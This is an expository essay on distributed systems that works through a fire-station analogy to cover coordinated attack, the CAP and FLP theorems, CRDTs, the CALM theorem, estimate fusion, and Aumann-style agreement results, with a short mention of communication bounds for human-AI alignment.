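So the stations can agree beforehand to withdraw their crews when the messages stop. No radio fault can then leave one station's crews in place for more than a minute after the other's have started to withdraw, but a single lost message sends everyone home. The proof does not rule out this plan, because both stations withdraw when they hear nothing. Likewise, an order to stop a distributed system is safer if the parts stop when they hear nothing than if they stop only when a message arrives.

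### How many messages are enough

Halpern and Moses note that the generals can attack together with high probability if they can assume something about how often messages get through, but they leave the details to the reader.

Suppose the radio loses one message in five, and each loss is independent of the others. A's staff send several copies of "light at five" and then light their fire regardless. B's staff light theirs if at least one copy arrives. A lights alone only if every copy is lost, which has a probability of 0.2ⁿ for n copies. The last column adds a 1 per cent chance that the mast is down all night.

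| Copies sent | Chance that A lights alone, independent losses | The same, with a 1 per cent chance that the mast is down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 1.00% |

When losses are independent, sending ten copies makes failure extremely unlikely. If the mast may be down, sending more than five copies is almost useless, because all the copies are lost together when it is. Halpern gives this kind of difficulty as a reason computer scientists usually leave probabilities out of the problem. Messages often fail because of congestion, the likelihood of which is very hard to estimate, and extra copies can add to it.

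Whether the risk is acceptable depends on the stakes. If doing nothing has a value of zero, then with five copies and independent losses, lighting is worthwhile on average as long as the harm from a lone fire is no more than about 3,100 times the benefit of a joint one. If the mast may be down, the limit falls to about 96 times.

Acknowledgements don't remove the risk. Suppose A's staff light only if they receive at least one of five acknowledgements from B. A's staff can then no longer light alone, but B's staff can, if a copy of the order arrives and all five acknowledgements are lost. The chance of that is again about 0.03 per cent. The stations can choose which of them acts without knowing whether the last message arrived, but one of them always has to.

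### The electronic mail game

So far, the stations have followed a procedure they agreed on for their common good. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, asked what happens when each player instead chooses what is best for themselves and messages fail only rarely. He showed that players may behave as if they had never communicated, even after confirming the facts to each other many times.

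Suppose that conditions are right for backfires on 49 nights in 100, and only the chief at A can tell which nights those are. On those nights, each chief scores 1 if both light backfires. On the other 51, each scores 1 if both hold back. A chief who lights alone loses 2 on any night, and all other outcomes score 0. When conditions are right, A's computer automatically sends a message to B's. B's computer confirms it, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 in 100 chance of being lost. Each chief sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

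The argument starts with the nights when conditions are wrong. A's chief knows they are wrong and holds back. If B's chief receives nothing, either conditions are wrong or the first message was lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives the chances of these as 0.51 and 0.49ε, where ε is the chance of losing a message. If ε is 1 per cent, B's chief can be 99 per cent sure that conditions are wrong, and should hold back too.

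Suppose conditions are right, and A's computer has sent one message but received no confirmation. Either the message was lost, which has a probability of 1 per cent, or it arrived and the confirmation was lost, which has a probability of 0.99 per cent. Given that no confirmation came, the probability that the message was lost is 50.25 per cent, and in that case B's chief holds back. If A's chief lights, the average score is at most −0.51, so it is better to hold back. B's chief, whose computer has sent one confirmation and received no answer, then faces the same choice with the same odds, and also holds back. The same argument applies for every number of messages, so both chiefs hold back even on a typical good night, when the computers exchange about a hundred.

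The chiefs could do much better without common knowledge if A's chief lit whenever conditions were right and B's chief lit whenever at least one message arrived. This would fail on only one good night in a hundred, and their average scores would be about 0.99 and 1.00 instead of 0.51. But A's chief has a reason to abandon the plan when no confirmation comes. If the computers sent only the first message, with no confirmations, A's chief would never see a confirmation go missing and would be 99 per cent sure that B had the message. Both chiefs would then do best by lighting, so in this game the confirmations make both players worse off.

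The number of confirmed levels is therefore a poor measure of how close the players are to common knowledge. In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a better one, common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief when everyone believes it with probability at least p, believes with probability at least p that everyone else does, and so on without end. If only one message is sent and it arrives, the chiefs have common p-belief with p at 0.99. With automatic confirmations, the last sender is always less than half sure that the last message arrived, so no number of confirmations produces that level of common belief. Gonczarowski and Moses find that when the loss from acting alone is finite, common p-belief, adapted to events at different times, determines whether players can coordinate. They also treat Rubinstein's game as a different problem from uncertain timing, because players in his game really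 do lack the benefits of common knowledge.

Rubinstein's result does not depend on the exact pattern of messages. *Faulty Communication* shows that it holds under more realistic timing and extends to groups larger than two whose members meet publicly but never all together. It may also hold if the players can choose whether to send each message. But it requires players who reason from the first message through every later one. Two chiefs who treated twenty confirmations as enough would usually light their fires together, and both would be better off.

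## When a broken link forces a choice between agreeing and acting

Most of what the stations do at night is less demanding than lighting two fires together. For example, a crew chief asks whether the bridge is open, and the staff check the map and answer. But if the mast is down, the staff at B must either answer from a map that may be out of date or decline to answer until the link comes back.

Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, generalized this problem in a talk in 2000, conjecturing that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Gilbert and Lynch defined the three terms precisely and proved the conjecture in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002). Engineers call the result the CAP theorem, after the initials of the three properties.

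### The theorem and its proof

Consistency here means linearizability, which requires a reading that begins after an entry has finished to return that entry or a later one, no matter which station made it. Availability means that every request to a working part gets a response, even if that part has lost contact with all the others. Gilbert and Lynch set no time limit, so a response after a week would count. Partition tolerance means that both guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

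Suppose some procedure meets all three conditions. Both maps show the bridge as open when the mast goes down. At 10:00 the staff at A mark the bridge as burned, and availability requires that they can finish the entry without hearing from B. At 10:30 a crew chief asks B about the bridge, and B's staff must answer too. They have received nothing from A, so they give the same answer they would give if A's staff had marked nothing, which is "open". But A's entry was complete before the crew chief asked, so consistency requires "burned", and the procedure violates consistency.

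The stations can have any two of the properties together. They can keep the only official map at A and have B's staff radio for every answer, which preserves consistency, but then B's staff can't answer when the link is down. Or B's staff can always answer from their own map, but the answers will sometimes be wrong. If the link never fails, the single map at A gives both consistency and availability.

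Gilbert and Lynch also consider a network with clocks, in which each message either arrives within a known time or never arrives. The conflict remains because B's staff can work out that a message is missing, but not what A's staff have written. Clocks do help on nights when the link works. Without them, B's staff can't distinguish a late message from a lost one, so any procedure that always gives an answer must sometimes give a wrong one, even if every message eventually arrives. With a timer, they can ask A, wait long enough for the question and reply to travel, and use their own map only if nothing comes. Their answers are then out of date only when the link has lost something. Gilbert and Lynch add a version in which the staff keep resending, so that once the link has worked without loss for a fixed period, every new reading reflects all entries completed before that period began.

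### Waiting on a link that works

The staff at B face the choice whenever they can't wait any longer for a reply. *CAP Twelve Years Later* (Brewer, 2012) describes a partition as a time limit on communication. When the limit passes, someone has to cancel the operation or go ahead without the other side, and trying again only postpones that decision. If a crew chief needs an answer in ten seconds and the reply takes twelve, the stations are partitioned for that question, even though nothing has broken.

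The database researcher Daniel Abadi extended CAP to cover intact links as PACELC. If there is a partition (P), designers trade availability (A) against consistency (C); else (E), they trade latency (L), the time an operation takes, against consistency (C). A formal proof followed, according to the survey *NoSQL Databases* (2020). Brewer gives two examples of trading latency against consistency. Yahoo's PNUTS system kept the master copy of a user's data near the user's usual location and updated distant copies later. Facebook kept all master copies in one place and let distant users read a nearer copy that might be out of date. After someone changed their own page, Facebook sent that person's read requests to the master copy for 20 seconds, by which time the nearer copy should have caught up.

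This waiting has a minimum, set by the longest time a message can take, d. Suppose the map has one line for crews that A has sent to the bridge and another for crews that B has sent, and both are blank. At the same moment, the staff at each station start to fill in their own line and then read the other. If each station completes both steps in less than d, it may do so before any message arrives. Both staffs then find the other line blank, and two crews set out. No single sequence of the four steps allows this. If A read B's line before B filled it in, A had already filled in its own, so B should have seen A's entry.

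So under sequential consistency, which requires only that such a sequence exist, the longest time for an entry plus the longest time for a reading must be at least d. Attiya and Welch prove this in *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability* (1994), strengthening a result by Richard Lipton and Jonathan Sandberg. Lipton and Sandberg's earlier paper, *PRAM* (1988), had proposed a shared memory that could become inconsistent, and presented it as simpler, faster and cheaper than existing systems.

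Designers can choose whether the wait falls on readings or entries. Attiya and Welch show that with perfectly synchronized clocks, readings can be instant if everyone who makes an entry waits for d before treating it as finished. Entries can be instant instead if every reader waits for d. Marios Mavronicolas and Robert Roth later found that the wait can also be divided between the two in any proportion. If the staff read the map a hundred times for each entry they make, the average wait on a 100-millisecond link is about one millisecond with instant readings and 99 milliseconds with instant entries.

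A shared list that people take things from is less flexible. Adding a tanker to the list can be instant, but Attiya and Welch prove that removing one takes at least time d in the worst case. Otherwise, both stations could take the same tanker before either heard from the other.

The table applies these minimums to a link with a 100-millisecond delay and to one between Earth and Mars at their farthest apart. The last row uses the result, cited in Kleppmann's *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015), that causal consistency with converging copies is the strongest level at which neither entries nor readings have to wait for the network.

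| Shared record | What takes time | 100-millisecond link | Earth to Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequentially consistent map, instant readings | Each entry | 100 milliseconds | 22 minutes |
| Sequentially consistent map, wait divided equally | Each entry and each reading | 50 milliseconds | 11 minutes |
| List of tankers to claim | Each claim | 100 milliseconds | 22 minutes |
| Causally consistent map | Nothing | No wait | No wait |

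Someone making entries one after another could complete 864,000 a day on the faster link and 65 on the link to Mars. If the staff have to ask a central station and wait for its reply, the times double, to 200 milliseconds and 44 minutes. A rover on Mars can use its own copy at once, as in the last row, but that copy still lacks news of anything that happened on Earth in the past 22 minutes.

Without perfect clocks, linearizable records also need at least u/2 for an entry and u/4 for a reading, where u is the difference between the longest and shortest delay. If a link's delay never varied, both minimums would be zero, but an entry and a reading would still take at least d in total. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) replaces partitions with latency, so that one rule covers both broken and slow links. The rule is a numerical relation between inconsistency, unavailability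 and latency, with CAP as a special case.

### Five stations split three and two

When two stations lose contact, neither has a better claim than the other to carry on alone. With five, the larger group can. Suppose an entry counts once three stations have accepted it, and anyone who wants a reading asks three stations and takes the newest version. Any two groups of three out of five have at least one member in common, so the reader always reaches a station that has the latest finished entry. (For linearizable readings, the reader must also pass the newest version on to three stations before using it, in case someone had only half finished the entry.)

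If the network splits three and two, the three stations carry on as before. Kleppmann points out that their waiting time depends only on the majority that answers fastest, so the length of the break doesn't affect them. The other two can detect that they are in the minority. They can neither add to the official map nor confirm that their copies are current. If they are the stations closest to the fire, the official map loses its best source of observations, because a majority rule counts stations without considering what each can see. If the network breaks into groups of two, two and one, no group has a majority, so none can update the official map.

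Requiring only a majority still helps a lot when failures are independent. If each station is unreachable 10 per cent of the time, at least three of the five are reachable 99.1 per cent of the time. A rule that required all five would work only 59 per cent of the time. Under Gilbert and Lynch's definition, however, the majority system is not available, because two working stations may reject requests. Kleppmann notes that many systems that are very reliable in practice fail the definition for similar reasons.

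### When one part may have stopped

A majority vote can fail to settle a decision. Suppose the five stations must choose whether to send the only helicopter north or south. Two vote north, two vote south, and the fifth is silent. If the fifth has burned down, the others could wait forever for its vote. If it is only slow and the others decide by some other rule, they must be certain that its vote, when it arrives, won't lead one of them to a different decision.

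Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision when messages may take any length of time and one part may stop. The parts have no synchronized clocks and cannot tell whether another part has stopped or is only slow. The result holds even though every message arrives intact and exactly once, at most one part stops, and none sends false messages. It also holds for a weak form of agreement, in which all parts that decide must choose the same option, each option must be possible for some set of starting votes, and at least one part must eventually decide.

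In the proof, a situation is open if either decision could still follow from it. Some set of starting votes must be open. The possible sets can be lined up from all south to all north, with one station's vote changing at each step. If none were open, two neighbours somewhere in the line would lead to different decisions. But if the station whose vote differs between them burned down before it sent anything, the other four would see the same thing in both cases and decide the same way, so at least one of the two sets must be open.

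Fischer and colleagues next show that any message on its way to station E can arrive late enough, after suitable other steps, to leave the decision open. If it couldn't, there would be two situations, one step apart, in which E's receipt of the message would commit the stations to north in one and south in the other. If that step happened at another station, the two events could happen in either order with the same result, so a situation already committed to one decision could lead to the other. If it happened at E, E might fall silent just before it, and the others would have to decide without E. Whatever they chose, E might only have been slow, and its delayed steps could still lead to the opposite decision.

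Repeating this argument gives a run in which every message arrives and every station keeps working, but nobody ever decides. The possibility that a station has failed is enough to prevent a decision. The timing of failures also matters. Fischer and colleagues describe a procedure that always succeeds if a majority of the stations are alive at the start and none stops after that. Each of the five stations waits to hear from two others, then reports its vote and which stations it heard from. From these reports, the stations can all identify the same core group of at least three and apply an agreed rule to its votes.

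"Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process" leaves open the possibility of agreement in practice. It suggests making more realistic assumptions about timing, or requiring only that the parts decide with probability 1.

Working systems commonly use timeouts: one part acts as leader and proposes decisions, and if the others hear nothing from it for some seconds, they choose a replacement. In protocols such as Paxos, which Google has used to reach agreement between distant data centres, a new leader needs the support of a majority and must keep any proposal that an earlier majority may have accepted. Replacing a leader that was only slow therefore wastes time but cannot produce two conflicting decisions. The parts could in theory go on replacing leaders forever, but this would take a long run of badly timed delays.

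The other remedy is to break ties at random. Suppose four stations are tied and each tosses a coin to choose its next vote. At least three will match with probability 5/8, so the chance that they are still tied after ten rounds is about 1 in 18,000. Real protocols need more safeguards, since stations may receive different votes in the same round, but they also rely on random choices to eventually break the tie, whatever the pattern of delays.

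### How much the theorem rules out

By 2012 Brewer considered the popular summary of CAP, "pick two of three", misleading. Designers can't choose to have no partitions, so a system meant to be both consistent and available will have to give up one of the two when the link breaks. While the link works, CAP gives designers little reason to give up either. Even during a break, the choice can differ from one operation to the next. B's staff might answer questions about roads from an old map but refuse to promise anyone a tanker. An online shop can take an order during a partition and charge the card afterwards. In Brewer's view, CAP excludes only a tiny part of what designers might want: perfect consistency and availability during a partition.

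He also calls partitions rare. That depends on the network. CENIC's had 500 in five years, and Kleppmann adds that very reliable networks are expensive, so most designers must expect a break sooner or later. But where partitions are rare, that is a reason not to give up consistency all the time, as designers commonly do, just to handle a few hours of failure. Lecture notes from the University of Washington, *The CAP theorem*, list this as the usual misinterpretation and quote the database researcher Michael Stonebraker's complaint that the theorem leads engineers to make "awful decisions". Saving time is a better reason to weaken consistency while the link is working.

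Kleppmann mainly objects to the definitions. Since Gilbert and Lynch accept an answer after any finite delay, B's staff could wait until the mast is repaired and still count as available. The theorem then applies only if a partition may last forever, and in that case the two maps can't even converge eventually. So the theorem as stated doesn't show that weakly consistent systems can stay available while strongly consistent ones can't, which is what many people cite it for. In Kleppmann's repaired version, if all messages eventually arrive, a procedure that always answers can guarantee eventual consistency but not linearizability. He doubts that this result is very interesting. He would rather measure availability as the share of requests answered within a limit, such as 500 milliseconds, and ask which operations slow down when the network does.

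This is a fair criticism of the formal statement, but it weakens the practical lesson less. A definition that lets B's staff wait three hours doesn't help a crew chief who needs to know about the bridge within a minute. If the definition includes any deadline shorter than the break, the original proof applies again. Brewer's looser account, which treats all three properties as matters of degree, is closer to what engineers experience, though Kleppmann is right that without exact definitions it is only a rule of thumb.

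### Records and the fire itself

All these results, like the standards for records, concern what people write down, but a bridge can collapse without anyone recording it. The central step of the CAP proof still applies to the bridge itself. While the link is down and B's staff have no other source of information, their actions can't depend on what only A's staff have seen, so they will give the same order whether or not A's lookout has seen the bridge collapse.

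B's staff can instead estimate whether the bridge is still open, which is better than repeating the old entry or saying nothing. Suppose the last report had the bridge open, and in these conditions a bridge has a 20 per cent chance of burning in any hour. After three hours of silence, the chance that it has burned is 49 per cent. If the route by the ford takes half an hour longer, and a crew that finds the bridge burned loses two hours, the ford is the better choice once that chance passes 25 per cent. B's staff should therefore rely on the old entry for about 77 minutes and then send crews by the ford. Their estimate would count as inconsistent in a database, since A's staff know for certain what B's staff only suspect, but crews can use it safely enough.

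B's staff may also learn of the change without a message from A, by seeing smoke over the bridge or meeting a driver who had to turn back. The proof assumes that a message from A is the only way they can find out. A broken radio link keeps the stations from seeing each other's records, but both can still observe parts of the same world.

Voting can't correct an error that everyone shares. Requiring a majority of the five stations protects them against a missing record, but if all five rely on the same faulty satellite image, they will all agree that the bridge is open. A station that can see the bridge directly may be right even when the other four disagree.

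The strict guarantees are most useful for facts that the stations create themselves, such as who has claimed the tanker. A claim is valid because the stations have agreed to it, so it is worth waiting for their agreement. The fire front's position doesn't depend on what they agree, and the front keeps moving while they wait.

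## Which records and beliefs can be merged after a separation

After three hours, someone repairs the mast on the ridge. Each station now has entries the other has never seen. The staff can combine some of them by a mechanical rule, without discussing them or undoing anything. No such rule helps with the others, because the stations have already acted in conflicting ways.

### Records that merge in any order

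A list that only grows is the easiest record to merge. Suppose two stations log fire sightings, each with a place and a time, and nobody deletes any. To merge the logs, the staff keep every sighting that appears in either.

*Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues, 2011) sets out the general conditions for this kind of merging. A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, is a record that staff can change at any station without consulting the others, and any two copies that have received the same changes match. The result of merging must not depend on the order in which copies arrive, how staff group the merges, or how many times the same copy arrives.

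All three conditions matter on a poor link. Reports arrive out of order, and a third station may merge with B before either hears from A. Some reports also arrive twice, because lost messages are usually resent. Combining two lists works in all these cases, since adding a sighting that is already on the list changes nothing.

A running total needs more care. Suppose A's staff have counted 30 evacuated villagers and B's staff 20. If each station kept one total and added whatever the other reported, a repeated message would count B's 20 villagers twice. In the version that Shapiro and colleagues describe, every copy has a separate entry for each station, which only that station may raise. A merge keeps the larger value of each entry. Suppose A's copy shows 30 for A and 12 for B, because B's last report is an hour old, while B's copy shows 25 for A and 20 for B. The merged copy shows 30 for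 A and 20 for B, however often they merge. Entries never fall, so the larger value is always the more recent. For a number that can fall, the stations keep one such counter for additions and another for subtractions.

The possible states of the record are partially ordered, every change moves the record up in that order, and a merge gives the lowest state at or above both copies. Shapiro and colleagues prove that the copies of any record with this structure converge if every change eventually reaches every working copy. The stations never need to vote, so the impossibility of guaranteed consensus doesn't affect them. As the CAP theorem requires, they give up linearizability, so a copy may be out of date.

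Sending the whole log at every merge wastes bandwidth on sightings that the other station already has. *ConflictSync* (2025) aims to reduce this waste. If the stations send only the changes instead of the whole log, the network has to deliver each change exactly once and in causal order.

Deletions are harder to merge. Suppose A's staff add the bridge to a list of dangerous places and then take the ford off it, while B's staff add the ford and then take the bridge off. The copies will converge whether the rule is that additions win or that removals win. If additions win, both places end up on the list, which could never happen on a single map because the last of the four steps would have been a removal. People have to decide which mistake they prefer. Additions should probably win on a list of dangers, and removals on a list of safe roads.

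### Conclusions that later news can't overturn

The staff often have to draw conclusions before their logs match. Suppose crew 3 won't release a pump until it gets a hose that crew 7 has, and crew 7 won't release the hose until it gets the pump. A's log shows one of these waits and B's log shows the other. Anyone who has both entries can tell that the crews are stuck, and no further entry will change that. But if A's staff want to take back a pump that seems unused, they first have to hear from everyone who could have lent it out, because an entry still on its way from B may show that someone is using it.

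These are versions of two computing problems, detecting deadlocks and freeing unused memory, that *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) uses to explain the CALM theorem. CALM stands for "consistency as logical monotonicity". A program P is monotonic if more input never removes anything from its output, so if the input S is part of the input T, then P(S) is part of P(T). According to the theorem, a program can be consistent without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Hellerstein conjectured this in 2010, and Ameloot and colleagues later proved it. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (Li and Lee, 2025) gives another proof.

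"Consistent" here means that the program ends with the same results whatever the order and timing of the messages. Those results may still be out of date, so the theorem is little help to a crew chief who needs to know about the bridge now. "Coordination" means messages that the stations have to exchange even if one of them already has all the data. A's log might contain every entry, but the staff would still have to ask B whether there were more.

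Hellerstein and Alvaro cite a finding that some leading key-value stores, a simple kind of database, can spend 90 per cent of their time waiting for coordination. A store that avoided coordination ran over a hundred times faster.

Designers can sometimes rewrite a task to make it monotonic. Amazon's shopping cart could record additions and deletions as two lists that only grow, so shoppers could change the cart without the servers coordinating. Checkout still needed coordination, because an addition that arrived late would be left out of the order. The solution was to attach a list of all the earlier changes to the checkout message. A server missing any of these changes waits for them, and doesn't have to ask every other server whether more are coming. Similarly, B's staff could end their night report with "this completes sightings 1 to 7".

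The same approach works for a changing fire. The stations can safely merge dated observations, such as "A's lookout saw the bridge standing at 10:00", because these remain true even if the bridge later falls. But the next message may overturn the conclusion that no later sighting contradicts an observation.

### The last reserve crew

Suppose one reserve crew is left when the mast goes down, and both stations promise it to someone, as they could with the fire retardant. Shapiro and colleagues define a conflict as a combination of concurrent changes that may each be correct alone but together break a rule that should always hold. Here, the rule is that the stations can't promise more crews than they have, and a CRDT doesn't enforce it. If the stations track the reserve with a pair of counters, their copies will converge on minus one.

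The CALM theorem shows why better merging can't solve this. "The crew is free" means that nobody has promised it, and an entry that arrives late can show that somebody had. To be sure the crew is free, each station has to hear from the other before promising it.

If there are ten crews, the stations can split them in advance, like the retardant, with an allowance of five each.

The harm done by dividing the reserve depends on how unevenly calls arrive. Suppose each of the two stations needs four crews on average during a break, and calls arrive independently and at random (a Poisson distribution). A shared reserve of ten crews would be too small in about 18 per cent of breaks. If each station has five crews instead, at least one station runs short in about 38 per cent. So in about 20 per cent of breaks, one station runs short even though ten crews would be enough for both.

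While the link works, the stations can shift the allowances to where the fire is worse. To give A two crews, B's staff first lower its allowance to three and then send A a numbered message. If the link loses the message, the two crews stay idle until B resends it, but nobody can promise them twice. A single helicopter can't be split this way, so the stations can assign it to one of them or, if their clocks agree closely enough, give it to A until midnight and to B afterwards.

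### Estimates that count the same evidence twice

Repeating a sighting in a list is harmless, but counting it twice in an estimate can make the estimate seem much more accurate than it is. Suppose each station estimates the fire's distance from the village, in hundreds of metres, with an error variance of 4. (The variance is the average squared error, so a typical error is about 200 metres.) If the two errors are independent, the average of the estimates has a variance of 2. If both stations took their estimates from the same satellite image, the average still has a variance of 4, but staff who assume independence will report 2.

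*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that treating estimates with overlapping information as independent leads to overconfidence. It lists decentralized networks and the reuse of old maps among the cases where the overlap is often unknown.

Sending combined estimates back and forth makes this worse. Staff who treat the estimates as independent add their precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance. Both stations start with a precision of 1/4. B's staff add A's estimate to their own and get 1/2. They send this back, and A's staff add it to theirs and get 3/4. After two more messages, B has 5/4 and A has 2. A's staff now report a variance of 0.5, or a typical error of about 70 metres, although nobody has looked at the fire again and the true variance is still 4.

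Julier and Uhlmann published a cautious alternative in 1997, called covariance intersection. For single numbers, the formula in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) becomes

1/P = ω/P_A + (1 − ω)/P_B

x = P × [ω x_A/P_A + (1 − ω) x_B/P_B]

Here x_A and x_B are the two estimates, P_A and P_B are their variances, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The two weights, ω and 1 − ω, add up to one, so the method never counts more evidence than one full estimate would provide. If both variances are 4, then 1/P is 1/4 for any ω, so P is 4. The table compares this value with the true variance of a simple average.

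| How the two errors are related | True variance of the average | Reported if staff assume independence | Reported by covariance intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Correlation of one half | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Identical | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The method is safe in every row, but it overstates the uncertainty in the first two. Staff who believe they may be 200 metres out, when 140 is more realistic, may evacuate a street unnecessarily. When the estimates are single numbers, using the ω that gives the smallest variance just returns the more precise estimate, and the other has no effect. If A's variance is 4 and B's is 1, the result is B's estimate with a variance of 1. If the two estimates are independent, combining them on that basis would reduce the variance to 0.8.

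The method is more useful when the stations have different strengths. Suppose A's estimate of the front's position has a variance of 1 from east to west and 16 from north to south, and B's variances are the reverse. With ω at one half, covariance intersection gives a variance of about 1.9 in both directions. That is twice the 0.94 that would be possible if the estimates were independent, but far better than 16. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) confirms that the method guarantees an upper limit on the error variance, but gives an example in which that limit is very conservative. Less cautious variants exist, including the one in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2025).

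The guarantee depends on each station reporting its own variance correctly. If the satellite image is a kilometre out of place and nobody knows it, covariance intersection still gives a variance of 4. Exchanging the observations themselves is better where the link allows it. If every observation has a label, such as "satellite image, 02:00", the stations can remove duplicates when they merge their logs, and each can calculate its estimate from the whole log.

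### Exchanging opinions instead of evidence

Sending a probability takes less bandwidth than sending a log, so the stations could exchange only their probability estimates, such as the chance that the bridge has burned, and see whether they come to agree.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors (their probabilities before seeing any evidence), and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal. Suppose it were common knowledge that A's staff put the chance of an event at 70 per cent and B's staff put it at 40. In every situation that fits what is common knowledge, A's staff have seen something that leads them to 70 per cent, so the chance over all these situations together must be 70 per cent. By the same argument for B, it must be 40. Both figures are for the same set of situations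 under the same prior, so they can't differ.

An unreliable link can't create common knowledge, but the theorem is still useful here. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) shows that when people have something close to common knowledge of each other's probabilities, those probabilities can differ only by a limited amount. The results also cover noisy communication.

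The two sides can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their current probabilities and updating on what they hear. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that this ends in agreement after a finite number of steps, although in some cases both sides repeat the same conflicting opinions until the last step. B's staff work out what A's staff must have seen to say 70 per cent and treat that as evidence, rather than haggling over the number.

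*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that 1/(δε²) messages are always enough for two people to agree within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Agreement within 0.1 with 90 per cent probability therefore takes at most 1,000 messages, however much each side knows. The limit holds because, as long as they disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square of their estimates by more than δε², and that average can't exceed 1. Two-bit messages also work, though the proven limit is then about 3,000 times higher. For a fixed δ, near agreement therefore takes at most on the order of 1/ε² bits.

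The probability of agreement in this result is calculated from the shared prior, so if the prior is wrong about the fire, the stations can expect to agree and still end up disagreeing. Aaronson also points out that this bears little resemblance to ordinary argument. In his example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent, and Alice, after hearing his estimate, puts it at 90 per cent. She should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 per cent on average, because hers already takes his into account.

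Agreement can also leave both sides ignorant. Suppose two observers each toss a fair coin and see only their own. Both put the chance that the coins match at one half. This is common knowledge, so exchanging their estimates teaches them nothing. If one told the other how their coin landed, the other would know whether the coins match.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense, because almost any change in the probabilities removes them. If each coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, an observer who sees heads will put the chance of a match at 51 per cent and one who sees tails will put it at 49, so each figure reveals which side the observer saw. But this depends on exact figures and perfect reasoning. If the coins land heads 50.1 per cent of the time and the observers round to the nearest whole per cent, as people do on a low-bandwidth link,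 both will say 50 again.

People who share only their opinions also can't tell whether they are relying on the same evidence. In an example from a review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong, a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90 per cent of the time. Someone tosses it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one toss, chosen at random, and neither knows which toss the other saw. If both see heads, each is 90 per cent sure that the coin favours heads. After exchanging these opinions, they settle on about 94 per cent. The right figure would be 90 per cent if they saw the same toss and 99 per cent if they saw different ones, and they could have worked out which applied by telling each other which toss they saw.

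For some problems, agreement does imply accuracy. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves this under a condition called rectangle substitutes, which roughly means that one person's information adds less the more one knows of the other's. The two coins violate it, since each is useless alone and decisive with the other. Even under this condition, agreement within ε guarantees accuracy only within 10ε^(1/3), so agreement within a millionth guarantees accuracy only within a tenth. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) adds that any problem meeting the condition can be solved with a fixed number of bits. As the number of bits a problem requires grows, the guaranteed benefit of agreement falls exponentially.

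### Different starting points and larger groups

Critics of Aumann's theorem have mostly attacked its assumption of a common prior. Suppose A's handbook gives a bridge near a fire a 20 per cent chance of burning in any hour, while B's handbook says 5 per cent. After three hours without news of the bridge, A's staff put the chance that it has burned at 49 per cent, and B's staff put it at 14 per cent. Each staff can know exactly how the other got its figure and still have no reason to change its own, so they would have to discuss the handbooks to settle the disagreement.

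Aaronson replies that different priors must have a cause, such as different schooling. Before that cause took effect, the two people had the same prior, so the difference comes from experience. He concedes that tracing the causes back to conception leads into metaphysics. The argument is sound but not very useful for the stations, because nobody at either one remembers all the fires that shaped the handbooks.

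Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption of a common prior and calculates how much communication larger groups need. He treats the alignment of AI systems with human values as a problem in which N agents, some human and some AI, must agree to within ε on M objectives. In the worst case, they must exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. Going from two agents to twenty multiplies this minimum by 100, and doubling the objectives doubles it.

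His general method takes at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of states the world could be in. The first term counts the messages needed to construct a common prior, so agents that start from different assumptions about a complicated world may have to exchange many messages. The second term is ten million times larger for twenty agents than for two. This is an upper limit, so a better method might need far fewer messages. The method also assumes that everyone knows what each agent could have observed, which is a strong assumption for stations that can't see each other's slopes.

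Even for two agents with limited computing power, one objective, a common prior and very loose standards of agreement, Nayebi's upper limit on the number of calculations far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. This limit also applies to a particular method, which requires the agents' conversation to look like one between perfect reasoners, so ordinary agents might need far less time. Nayebi proves, however, that methods of this type can take exponentially long when the agents disagree about very rare events.

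Nayebi argues in *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a summary of his work, that training an AI system on large amounts of text beforehand doesn't avoid the minimum, because bits count toward it whenever the agents exchange them. A reader agreed, but objected that such training already supplies about 10¹⁵ bits and that some bits are much easier to exchange than others. The theorem still holds, but the objection matters a great deal in practice. Station crews that train together from the same handbook can agree on much before they separate, and then use the radio only for what they have seen since.

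## How much communication a shared model needs

Parts of a distributed system that start with the same model need to send each other only new information. That information can still mislead a distant part if it is old or leaves too much out, and these two errors have to be worked out separately.

### The error that delay leaves

Suppose A's staff want to know the wind speed on the eastern slope. It averages 30 kilometres an hour with a standard deviation of 10 kilometres an hour, so its variance σ² is 100. Gusts push the speed away from its average, and it then drifts back. The usual simple model for this is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. After the memory time T, which we set at one hour, a deviation has shrunk on average to 37 per cent of its original size.

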